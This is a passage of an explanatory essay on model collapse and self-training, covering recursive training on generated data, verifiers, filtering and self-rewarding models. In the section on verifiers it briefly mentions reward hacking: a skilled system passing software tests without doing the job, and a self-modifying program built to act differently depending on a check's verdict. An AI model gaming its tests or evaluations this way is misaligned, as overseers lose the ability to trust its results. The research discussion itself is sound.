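In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with images. MAD stands for "model autophagy disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained one kind of image generator on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on 60,000 handwritten digits, with a new model trained from scratch in each generation. They measured quality by the share of generated images that resembled real ones, and variety by the share of real images that resembled something the model generated.

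They compared three loops, which differ in how much real data each new model gets.

| Loop | Training data after the first generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only generated images | Quality and variety both fall |
| Synthetic augmentation | The original real images plus generated ones | Quality and variety both fall, but more slowly |
| Fresh data | New real images plus generated ones | No continuing decline if there is enough new real data |

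The results for the first two loops come from unbiased sampling, in which the generator draws at random from everything it has learned. In the fully synthetic loop, a faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

In practice, people usually pick out the best images from a generator or adjust a setting that makes its output more typical and less varied. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias with a number, λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means producing only the most typical images. When they set λ to 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, image quality in the fully synthetic loop held up or even improved, but variety fell much faster than with unbiased sampling. The digits stayed legible, but the model ended up producing essentially one version of each.

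For a normal distribution, sampling with bias λ multiplies the variance by λ in every generation, on top of any chance losses. With λ = 0.8, only about 11% of the variance is left after ten generations, and a larger sample doesn't prevent this. The results showing slow collapse therefore don't apply to a loop that systematically prefers typical output. This is also a reason not to judge a loop by its individual outputs, since every digit can look fine when the set has lost nearly all its variety.

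The synthetic augmentation loop is the more realistic test, because developers normally keep the data they have. For the faces, the training set contained all 70,000 real photographs plus 70,000 generated images from every earlier model, so by the sixth generation only a sixth of the data was real. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of real data can delay the decline but not prevent it. That seems stronger than these experiments can support, since they covered only about six generations of faces and ten of digits, which makes it hard to tell whether the decline would continue or level off.

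In the fresh data loop, the models settled at a level of quality that did not depend on how good the first model was. A moderate amount of generated data could even help by acting like a larger real dataset, because each model's output carries some information from real images that later models never train on directly. In simulations with normal distributions and biased sampling, though, generated data did harm beyond a certain amount, and that amount was smaller when the sampling favored typical output more strongly.

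### Why more generated data stops helping

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers may not be able to make up for the faults of generated data by using more of it, even if it is cheap.

Their simplest model treats knowledge as a list of facts, ranked from most to least common. The fact at rank i appears with probability proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. An idealised learner gets a fact right if it appeared at least once in training, and wrong otherwise.

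After T real examples, the learner has probably seen every fact whose probability is above about 1/T. These are roughly the first T^(1/β) facts on the list, and the learner's error is the total probability of the rest. The facts beyond rank r have a total probability of about r^(−(β−1)), ignoring constant factors. Setting r = T^(1/β) gives an error of about T^(−(β−1)/β), which keeps falling as T grows.

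Now suppose the examples come from a model that never produces any fact beyond rank k. The learner can't pick those facts up from any amount of this data, so their total probability is added to the error:

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

Only the first term depends on T. The second is a floor.

With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, for example, the first term is T^(−1/3) and the floor is 0.01. At first, eight times as much data halves the error. The two terms are equal at a million examples, and beyond that, more generated data reduces the error by less and less. A plateau here means that the new model stops improving as its dataset grows, even though nothing is wrong with its training.

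The tail gets cut off for two main reasons. First, a common setting for sampling from language models discards the least likely next tokens because many of them are mistakes, but some are just rare. Second, the generating model had limited data itself. If it trained on T₀ real examples, it missed the facts beyond about rank T₀^(1/β), which is again 10,000 for a million examples and β = 1.5. The floor is then about the same as the generating model's own error, so a model that only copies another can't learn more than the original did.

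Over n generations, each adding its own losses, the error becomes

error ≈ T^(−c) + n × T₀^(−c), where c = (β−1)/β,

so the floor rises in proportion to the number of generations. If the tail gets thinner but does not end, the error keeps falling with more data, though more slowly than it would with real data.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model. The model wrote the last 32 tokens of about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages, each 128 tokens long, and the next model trained on those. The first generation's text was still useful for training, but with a clear limit, and the second generation's was much less useful. Mixing in 2% of the original text reduced the damage considerably.

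They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For random pairs, this divisor is usually small. The chance that it equals k is proportional to 1/k², so large divisors form a long tail. A model trained on correct answers learned new divisors in sudden bursts, while one trained on another model's answers never learned some of them. A short program could have checked every answer, but the experiment did not use one, and checkable answers can help only if the training loop includes the check.

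### The assumptions behind these results

The collapse results hold under particular conditions, and later work mostly disputes whether those conditions are realistic.

The case for degradation rests partly on the assumption that each generation discards most or all of the older data. The proofs about normal distributions assume that a model trains only on the newest output, but old web pages largely remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) challenges this assumption. Suresh and colleagues report that it found no collapse in several types of model when synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025) proves for two simple models that collapse happens unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the older data stays in the training set.

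These findings partly conflict with the slow decline that Alemohammad and colleagues saw in their augmentation loop. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the problem, where later models level off at a lower quality than the first, from preventing it, where they stay at least as good as the first. A developer might accept a small permanent loss under mitigation, but the later models would still be worse than the first.

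The experiments also simplify the web by having each model learn from its own predecessors. In practice, models from many companies train on overlapping data and on one another's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this. This mixing could spread one model's errors to the others or restore material that a single model had lost.

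Collapse can also affect large and recent models. Xie and Hu (2026) cite evidence that larger models can amplify it, and they describe it as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. In their survey, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) still list it among the limits of self-improvement.

The most important assumption for self-training is that nobody selects the outputs. In all these loops, the next model trains on whatever the last one produced, good or bad, and the only bias is toward typical output. Most deliberate self-training, however, filters its data. In the addition experiment by Lee and colleagues, a crude filter on answer length was enough to prevent the decline.

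## The case that games and mathematics allow it and culture does not

The third view is that self-training can keep working in formal domains, where a computer can apply the rules to determine whether a result is valid or who has won, but fails in cultural domains, where the standards are people's conventions, tastes and judgements. People who hold this view explain the difference between AlphaZero's success and the collapse experiments by what each training loop could check its output against.

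The argument has five premises:

1. Self-training improves a system only if some signal separates its better outputs from its worse ones.
2. In a formal domain, the rules supply that signal at every level of skill.
3. In a cultural domain, whether an output is good depends on what people accept, value or understand.
4. A closed loop cannot ask people, so it can consult only its own copy of their standard, which it learned before the loop closed.
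5. Nothing in the loop corrects the errors in that copy, so the system learns them too.

If all five are true, a closed loop can keep getting better at Go or at proving theorems, but its essays will improve only as far as its copy of human taste allows, and they may get worse.

Every game AlphaGo plays against itself is "a genuine game" in which the winner did something right, as a Reddit user called felis-parenthesis argues in a post quoted by the website The Jolly Contrarian. This is true even when both players are terrible, since one of them still wins. A model can also write a genuine essay, but writing it doesn't show that the essay is any good.

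The post predicts that a language model trained on its own output would drift "first into surrealism and then psychosis". The jackrabbit text from Shumailov and colleagues' ninth model fits that prediction fairly well. But the text is weak evidence that culture differs from mathematics, because Lee and colleagues' addition model also got worse when nothing filtered its output.

### Who has argued this

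The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related argument in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. A computer that wins at chess or Go wins the real game, he writes, even though its board is digital. A program that drives a simulated car or designs a simulated rocket is solving a different and probably easier problem than the real one. Accurately simulating a police officer directing traffic, for example, would require simulating the officer's brain. Engineers who overlook a possible failure when designing a rocket will probably leave it out of the simulator too.

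Timothy Lee's argument doesn't divide the world into formal and cultural domains, because it also applies to rockets. A rocket that explodes has failed whatever anyone thinks of it, but the test that counts takes place outside the computer, as it does for an essay. A closed loop therefore needs both an objective standard and a way to apply it inside the computer.

The essay *Self-Play By Analogy* compares chess with language. A group of adults left alone with tic-tac-toe for a year would end up playing it the same way as everyone else, because bad strategies lose. If they were isolated for long enough, though, they would develop a dialect, because nothing would pull their language back towards that of other speakers. The essay predicts that a language model talking to itself would also develop a dialect, and that its beliefs would drift, as the views of like-minded people often become more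 extreme when they talk only to each other. This happens to people partly because of social pressure, which the essay assumes a model does not feel, and partly because they have a limited supply of arguments, as a model in a closed loop certainly does.

*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes the rules of Go as a noiseless verifier and says that open-ended domains have none. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every claim in an essay can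 take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but testing it would take years.

Published work follows this pattern. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 domains and found that 53 of them relied on the three strongest of five levels of verification. Eight of the domains had no loops. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) likewise found that self-play studies cluster in verifiable domains. These findings show where researchers have built loops, which may differ from where loops can work, because researchers may prefer problems where success is easy to measure.

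### Does a loop need an outside standard?

The first premise is hard to deny, but it requires only some signal, which can come from the model itself. Someone who could never write a good comedy sketch may still be able to pick the funniest of ten. A model that is likewise better at judging essays than writing them could write many, train on the ones it rates highest and improve without outside help.

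So the argument allows some improvement in cultural domains, but it predicts a plateau once the model can no longer identify anything better than what it usually writes. If the model is a much better judge than writer, that plateau could be well above where it started. *SCOPE* (2026) applies this idea to research questions and writing. It has a model score answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, and uses no human-written prompts or reference answers.

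A "ChatGPT-Zero", a chatbot that learned from scratch as AlphaZero did, would be in a much worse position because, with no human text to start from, it would have no copy of human standards. Two such systems could talk to each other forever, and nothing would lead them to English.

### Do rules supply the signal at every level?

AI systems can keep improving at Go on data they generate themselves. Every finished game has a winner, and when a program plays a copy of itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay competitive. In mathematics, a proof checker is less helpful to a system that is just starting to learn, because it rejects every failed proof without showing which came closest. A system that can't yet prove anything needs easier theorems, which someone has to supply or the system has to invent.

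A system that rewrites its own program also faces a mathematical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no check that always finishes can accept every new version that is a real improvement and reject every other one. The difficulty comes from proposals that refer to themselves. For example, a proposed program could contain a copy of the check, run it on itself, and then perform badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong. The problem remains even if the check uses randomness or is hidden from the system that makes the proposals.

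Limiting how long each evaluation runs and how many proposals there are restores the guarantee, but only for performance within those limits. Go and Lean largely avoid the problem because a game ends and a proof is a finite text, so the computer can examine a finished object without having to predict everything a program might do.

Mathematics is also less purely formal than the premise suggests. Mathematicians want theorems that explain something or connect distant subjects, and, as in Schaul's example, a proof checker can't pick those out. Nor can it tell whether a formal statement captures what its author meant. Chen and colleagues separate two judgements that nobody can yet verify in open-ended research: what to work on, and what counts as better. In mathematics, a proof checker can settle much of the second, but it can't determine what to work on.

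### Is culture without rules?

Go is also a convention, since people invented its rules. But they settled those rules in advance, in enough detail that a particular game can be judged without asking them. Nobody has set such detailed rules for judging poetry, and readers who agree that a poem is good may disagree about why.

Parts of culture do have usable rules. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, and some language games have a winner. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Adversarial Taboo, in which one player knows a secret word and tries to get the other to say it unknowingly, while the other tries to guess it. But winning at Taboo is only a small part of using language well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that competitive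 self-play is "too narrow" because it mainly develops skills such as negotiation and strategy.

There are broader checks, but each has a serious weakness:

- Predicting unseen human text gives an exact score. But it rewards resemblance to what people already write, which was a poor guide to AlphaGo Zero's strength. It also needs new human text, which opens the loop.
- Whether a listener understands is closer to the purpose of most language. If the listener is another copy of the model, though, the two may understand each other in a way that nobody else can.
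- Sales reflect real choices by real people. They also reflect price and advertising, and a loop that waits for customers is not closed.

Using a copy as the listener causes trouble because self-play works differently in cooperation than in competition. As Liao, Tomlin and Klein point out in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), theory guarantees that self-play leads to optimal play in competitive games, but most language tasks are at least partly cooperative. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy protects a player against any opponent, whereas in a cooperative game many conventions can work equally well. If two copies of a model both call a hat a "shoe", they will get a perfect score together, but other listeners will misunderstand them.

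A dialect works well for the people who speak it. Similarly, AI systems that develop a dialect by training on their own output may communicate with each other as well as before, even as they become worse at communicating with humans. No score computed within the training loop would detect that decline.

### Can the loop correct its copy?

A strictly closed loop has no human input, by definition, but most generated text on the web did not come from one. People choose what to publish, edit it and point out its mistakes. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives a way to measure how much information selection alone adds. Picking one output out of 1,024 adds at most 10 bits, because log₂ 1,024 = 10. That is tiny compared with the length of an essay, but it carries a human judgement that the model did not have. The argument against closed loops therefore has little bearing on a model that trains on text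 people have selected.

Even an excellent copy of human preferences would go out of date. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* observes that nobody in 2025 could hire people to rate text as they would have in 2020, while a model from 2020 still reflects the preferences of its time. Such a record is useful to historians, but a closed loop would keep training towards the tastes of the year it started.

A model can correct some of the copy's errors. If its judgements are noisy, averaging many of them removes much of the noise. It can also look for contradictions. If it prefers essay A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences should be reconsidered.

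However, neither method can find an error that the model makes consistently. Suppose the model slightly overrates long sentences. At first this hardly matters, because the essays it picks are mostly better, if a little wordy. Once the essays become hard to improve, longer sentences are still an easy way to raise the score, and the loop starts to select for them. Averaging a thousand of the model's ratings would reduce the noise but not the bias. In Go, by contrast, a program that overrates a certain move can search further ahead and find that the move loses.

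The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. In a cultural domain, a closed loop can remove random errors and inconsistencies, but it can't reliably detect where its standard consistently differs from people's. How much this matters depends on how closely the model's standard matched people's at the start and how strongly training optimizes for that standard.

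### Three questions to ask of any domain

Many fields fall between the formal and the cultural. Historians can check dates against the archives, but no document can establish why an empire fell. A patient's recovery is an objective fact that may take years to observe and have several causes. Lawyers can look up whether a case exists but may disagree about what it implies. A computer can run a program, while the quality of the program's design only becomes clear when other people have to change it.

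Asking three questions is therefore more useful than sorting whole fields into two groups. Is there a verifier? Does it stay reliable as the system becomes more skilled? Does it cover what people care about?

| Domain | Is there a verifier? | Does it stay reliable as skill rises? | Does it cover what people care about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes, the rules | Yes, since better play cannot change how the game is scored | Almost entirely, if the aim is to win |
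| Lean proofs | Yes, the proof checker | Yes, apart from bugs in the checker | Validity, but not importance or whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Software | Partly, by running tests | Less so, since a skilled system may find ways to pass the tests without doing the job | The behaviour tested, but not clear design or unforeseen uses |
| Poetry | Only for form, such as line count | Yes for form, but it gives no further guidance once the form is correct | Very little |
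| Legal advice | Only for details, such as whether a cited case exists | Yes for those details, but not for the strength of an argument | A small part, since clients also want sound judgement about their situation |

Wei's five properties mostly concern the first question. His requirement that a check closely track quality also relates to the other two. But a check can track the quality of today's outputs and stop doing so when a stronger system starts searching for its weaknesses.

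The answers also point to different problems. Without a verifier, a closed loop has to rely on a judge and inherits that judge's errors. If the verifier becomes unreliable, reward hacking is likely. If it is reliable but narrow, the system may really keep improving, but only at the part of the task the verifier covers.

People can change some of these answers. Wei notes that preparation can make a task much easier to check, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or thorough tests for a program. *MetaRSI / RSI2* concludes that the way to extend self-improvement to more domains is to build verifiers for them. This is practical for much of software and some of law. It is much less clear what a verifier for poetry would compute, and a program trained to predict readers' reactions would just be another copy of their taste.

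## When generated data helps and when it harms

Most of the collapse experiments discarded older data, and none checked the generated data for mistakes, so they don't show whether self-training itself causes collapse.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Linear regression is simple enough to give an exact answer. The model is a list of d weights, and it predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by its weight and adding the results. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues start from T real examples, whose answers include random noise with variance σ². They fit a first model to these examples, use it to generate new noisy answers to the same inputs, fit a second model, and so on. The first model's error on real data, leaving out noise that nobody could predict, is

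E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n × E₁, as Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown. If the data accumulate, the error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁,

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

When each new batch of generated data replaces the old data, each model inherits all the noise from earlier models and adds its own. When the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the training data, so its noise shifts the weights only 1/n as far and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

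Accumulation also means training on more data, and that alone might explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore consider a third arrangement, which discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time, with the nth dataset n times the size of the original. The error is then roughly (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × E₁.

| Generations | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
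|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. Extra synthetic data greatly slows the growth in error, but the error stops growing only when the old data is kept.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, training each generation from scratch. Replacing the existing data with generated stories raised the loss on real stories for every model, while adding generated stories to the existing data left the loss level or slightly lower. A model that generates molecular shapes behaved similarly. Images were an exception, since a face generator's error still rose slowly when generated images were added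 to the existing data, and glasses and accessories disappeared from its faces. This fits the slow decline that Alemohammad and colleagues saw, and nobody has a good explanation of why images differ.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. It still served as real data because it came from outside the loop and stayed in the training set.

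Training on all the accumulated data takes more computation with each generation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tried this in five settings, including language-model pretraining and fine-tuning. The loss rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off.

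They also worked out that if each generation adds 100 new points to the existing data, the bell curve from the earlier section keeps about 98% of its variance on average, however long the loop runs. If the new points replace the old ones, the curve eventually loses all its variance. They found that adding a little synthetic data lowered the loss when real data was scarce, but any amount raised it when real data was plentiful.

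Training on a fixed-size sample of old and new data is probably the closest of these arrangements to what developers do. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, base that judgement on published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models, whose developers reused old datasets and added newer web text. This evidence is a little dated, because most developers have said little about their training data since 2023. Vu and colleagues also find that models can learn things from one another's outputs that were missing from their own data, but become more alike as a result.

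### What counts as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* appears to contradict all this. In it, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They also study linear regression, but with a single training set that mixes real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than weights, the error is approximately

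σ²d/n + p²c²,

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic answers and the right ones, leaving out noise. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the second is a floor.

Cutting the synthetic share by a factor of ten lowers the floor by a factor of a hundred. With d = 100 and σ² and c² both equal to 1, 10% synthetic data gives a floor of 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001, and the terms are equal at a million examples. So a 1% share of bad data eventually stops improvement in this model, but at a very low error.

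The result assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed, that the synthetic answers stay equally wrong however much data there is, and that nobody selects the better ones. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not remove the floor unless the weight goes to zero. In experiments with language models, the effect was milder than in the theory. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed real stories with fairly good ones generated by a small GPT-2 model, adding data still helped, but more slowly. They expected a plateau eventually but did not observe one.

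The two regression results are compatible because they use different baselines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare later models with the first one, while Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. After ten generations of accumulation, a model has ten times as many examples as the first. If all of them were real, its error would be about a tenth of the first model's error, E₁, but it is 1.55 times E₁. The error never rises much above E₁, but the extra generated data doesn't reduce it below E₁ either.

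Whether this counts as collapse depends partly on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions. Some require the error to grow without limit or rise catastrophically, some count any increase over training on real data alone, and others concern vanishing variance, lost rare cases, or invented content. By its count, the regression collapses under two of the eight definitions when data accumulates and under four when each generation's data replaces the last. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that averages over many runs can mislead, because a developer can afford to train only one sequence of large models and cares about what happens in that one.

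Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the alarming predictions mostly depend on the unrealistic assumption that new data replace all the old. They expect average performance to hold up but think models will lose some rare knowledge, though nobody can yet estimate how much. This seems to me a correct reading of the mathematics, but the claim about average performance is better supported than the one about rare knowledge. The bounds for accumulation concern average error, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work connecting them to the survival of rare cases. The disappearing glasses suggest that rare cases can be lost even when average error stays low. Several of the position paper's authors also wrote the accumulation studies, so the paper is not an independent assessment of those studies.

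On the web, models learn from many sources besides themselves. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and data sources as a network whose links show what each model learns from. In their analysis, a model avoids collapse if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as human data, but it collapses if even one of its sources is a model that learns only from itself, no matter how good its other sources are.

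### How good a filter has to be

Keeping old data limits the damage, but improving on the first model takes a filter, which need not be very accurate.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a task with two possible labels. A model labels the examples and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter then keeps each correctly labelled example with probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a new model trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate if

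p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns exactly the wrong labels if p is above that threshold.

The condition is that most of the surviving labels must be right. Suppose a model labels 1,000 examples and gets 700 wrong. A filter that keeps all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 300 right and 210 wrong, which is good enough. If the model had got 800 wrong, the same filter would leave 200 right and 240 wrong, and training would fail. Real datasets are finite, so the shift from success to failure is more gradual in practice. In simulations with a weak filter, about 10,000 selected examples worked better than a larger number.

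Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that calculates eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra. After training on 200,000 correct examples, the network came within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of problems. When it generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that close on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close on only 19.2%. The network could often produce a good answer, but its probability ratings didn't reliably identify it.

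Next they trained new networks on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a filter, the new networks did worse than the original, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new networks matched the original when the filter kept every right answer and slightly more than half of the wrong ones. That is more lenient than the formula suggests, probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common one without being a majority.

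For news summaries there is no such exact check. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all of them. They compared three ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- Similarity to the human summary worked best. Training on the closest eighth even beat training on every human-written summary. The test used the same measure of word overlap as the filter, however, which gave this method an advantage.
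- Llama 3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, did about as well as choosing at random. Being better at a task did not make it better at spotting Llama 2's good attempts.
- Llama 2's own preferences produced a model better than the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the articles, most of which Llama 2 had not seen in its first round of fine-tuning.

In the last result, the articles supplied new human writing, so the improvement did not rely only on generated data. The eigenvalue network had no comparable source of new information, and its own preferences did not help.

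### Why gains can stop after a few rounds

Feng and colleagues' theory covers one round of filtering and training. Over many rounds, the filter's own mistakes become more important.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, a model's answers average 12, and a filter favours answers near 10.5. Training on the answers that pass pulls the model's average towards 10.5, so the early rounds bring large gains. Later rounds can't move it past 10.5, and a model that started at 10.2 would get worse.

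In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove for linear regression that filtering generated data, using a person or a better model, can improve results in the short term, but that in the long run the model settles at what they call the filter's "knowledge center". That can still be far better than having no filter. After 40 rounds of training on generated handwritten digits, the model trained with filtering produced clear digits, while the one trained without it produced badly degraded ones.

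*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) considers a filter that knows the right answers and accepts anything within a distance δ of them. The model's answers scatter randomly around its slightly wrong estimate, with standard deviation s. If s is large compared with δ, the accepted answers fall fairly evenly on both sides of the right one, and training on them removes most of the model's error. Retraining all the weights multiplies the part of the squared error that comes from the original model by about (δ/s)⁴, ignoring constants. If δ is half of s, about a sixteenth of that part remains. With a tight enough filter, this reduction repeats in every round.

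If the model is already close to correct and its answers vary little compared with δ, the filter accepts nearly all of them, and the model relearns its own error. Some randomness in the answers therefore helps, but too much adds noise.

A stricter filter can also make the model worse, because it leaves fewer examples and can favour questions that the model already answers well. When Sheen and Zhou updated only some of the model's weights, as developers often do to save computation, tightening the filter first lowered the error and then raised it.

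The amount of data in each round matters too. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that training on a constant amount of filtered data per round improved performance at first and then made it worse. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier gains, although these sometimes reversed after very long training.

### A test on larger language models

Much of this evidence comes from small models or simplified mathematics. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of capable open language models. OLMo-2's pretraining text is public, so they could also measure perplexity on it.

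In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued training on them. The table shows the results when it wrote from an empty prompt. The score is an average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

| Round | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
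| 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

The declines are small but steady. Beginning each text with 3 or 64 tokens of real text did not prevent them, and no setting raised the average score in any round. When GPT-4o compared samples of the generated text with the original pretraining text, it picked the original more often each round.

The only encouraging result, a drop in the 13B model's perplexity from 9.61 to 9.32 after the first round, is probably not a real improvement. The average score fell in the same round, and in a separate control comparison with the same set-up, perplexity rose slightly, from 10.50 to 10.60.

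Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter, though only on the 7B model and for one round. The model generated three billion tokens, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Training on the middle third gave a score of 59.9, which recovered the small loss from unfiltered training but did not improve on the starting model. Perplexity on real text still rose, which is not surprising because a model's perplexity on its own text is a poor guide to quality.

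To check whether the training procedure was at fault, they repeated it with a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second stage of pretraining. That raised the 7B model's score to 60.6 but left the 13B model at 65.3. A billion tokens, real or synthetic, may be too few to improve the larger model. Its failure to improve with synthetic text is therefore weak evidence against it, though the drop in its score after that training is more informative.

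Nakamura and colleagues conclude that simple self-training inherently leads to collapse, and that the improvements other researchers report probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. The first claim is too broad because they never tested mixing the original text back in, which made a large difference in the smaller experiments. The second is an inference from other people's results, since they did not run a designed pipeline themselves.

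The inference is reasonable, and the eigenvalue experiment supports it, where the same generated answers did harm without a filter and helped with one. But "human-designed" covers very different kinds of help, from a stronger model that keeps correcting the answers to a rule people supply once, such as the length filter in Lee and colleagues' addition experiment.

### Synthetic data in pretraining today

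Developers now pretrain on large amounts of synthetic text, but much of it starts from human writing. A model rewrites a web page, for example to make it clearer or put it in another format. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), a paper on NVIDIA's data-generation software, reports that rewritten and expanded web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens.

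A large 2025 study by Kang and colleagues found that models need fewer training tokens to reach a given loss when developers mix rewritten text with natural text, but not when they use rewritten text alone. This fits the experiments on keeping old data. Rewriting plausibly improves efficiency because it can present the same facts in forms that are easier to learn from. The facts come from the original page or from what the rewriting model had already learned.

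For code, a computer can do some of the filtering. Greco and colleagues describe a pipeline that writes queries in SQL, a language for searching databases. It samples a database layout, writes a request in English, generates a query to answer it, and checks that the query is valid SQL. A judge then scores the query against a rubric, because a valid query may still answer the wrong question. The pipeline can reject failures before they reach the training set.

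Fine-tuning offers clearer measurements of the gains. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that an average score can hide declines in particular skills. Training Llama 3 on accumulated synthetic problems improved it in areas of school mathematics where it was already strong, such as questions about money, but made it worse in weak areas such as algebra. They then designed a method that identifies a model's weak skills, has the model write new problems that target them, and keeps the problems on which its answers disagree moderately.

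| Model | Average score at start | After training on human data | After training with Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 61.52 |

The gains are modest, just under two points over four tests, but larger than the gains from human data. The models wrote the new problems themselves, while a stronger outside model checked and corrected the answers.

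None of these methods is a closed loop. Rewriting draws on new human pages, and Luo and colleagues' method draws on the stronger model's knowledge. The SQL pipeline comes closer, because a program can check validity indefinitely without new data. But people still choose which kinds of databases and requests to cover, and NVIDIA's software is designed for users to inspect a small sample and revise the instructions before generating the full dataset.

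## Whether a model can be its own judge

The filters that gave the clearest gains so far had help from outside the model, such as a program that had the correct answers. In a closed loop without a verifier, the model has to judge its own work. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a model may be able to recognise mistakes that it couldn't avoid making. For example, a hard sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check once the grid is finished.

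Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, made an influential early attempt to train a model on its own judgements. They worried that a reward model trained on human preferences might be limited by human ability, and that it stays fixed while the model it scores improves. So they had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 score its own answers and trained it to prefer the ones it rated higher. Over three rounds it got better at both following instructions and judging, and it then beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval 2.0. But that leaderboard also relies on a model's judgement, and three rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued.

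### The gap between generating and verifying

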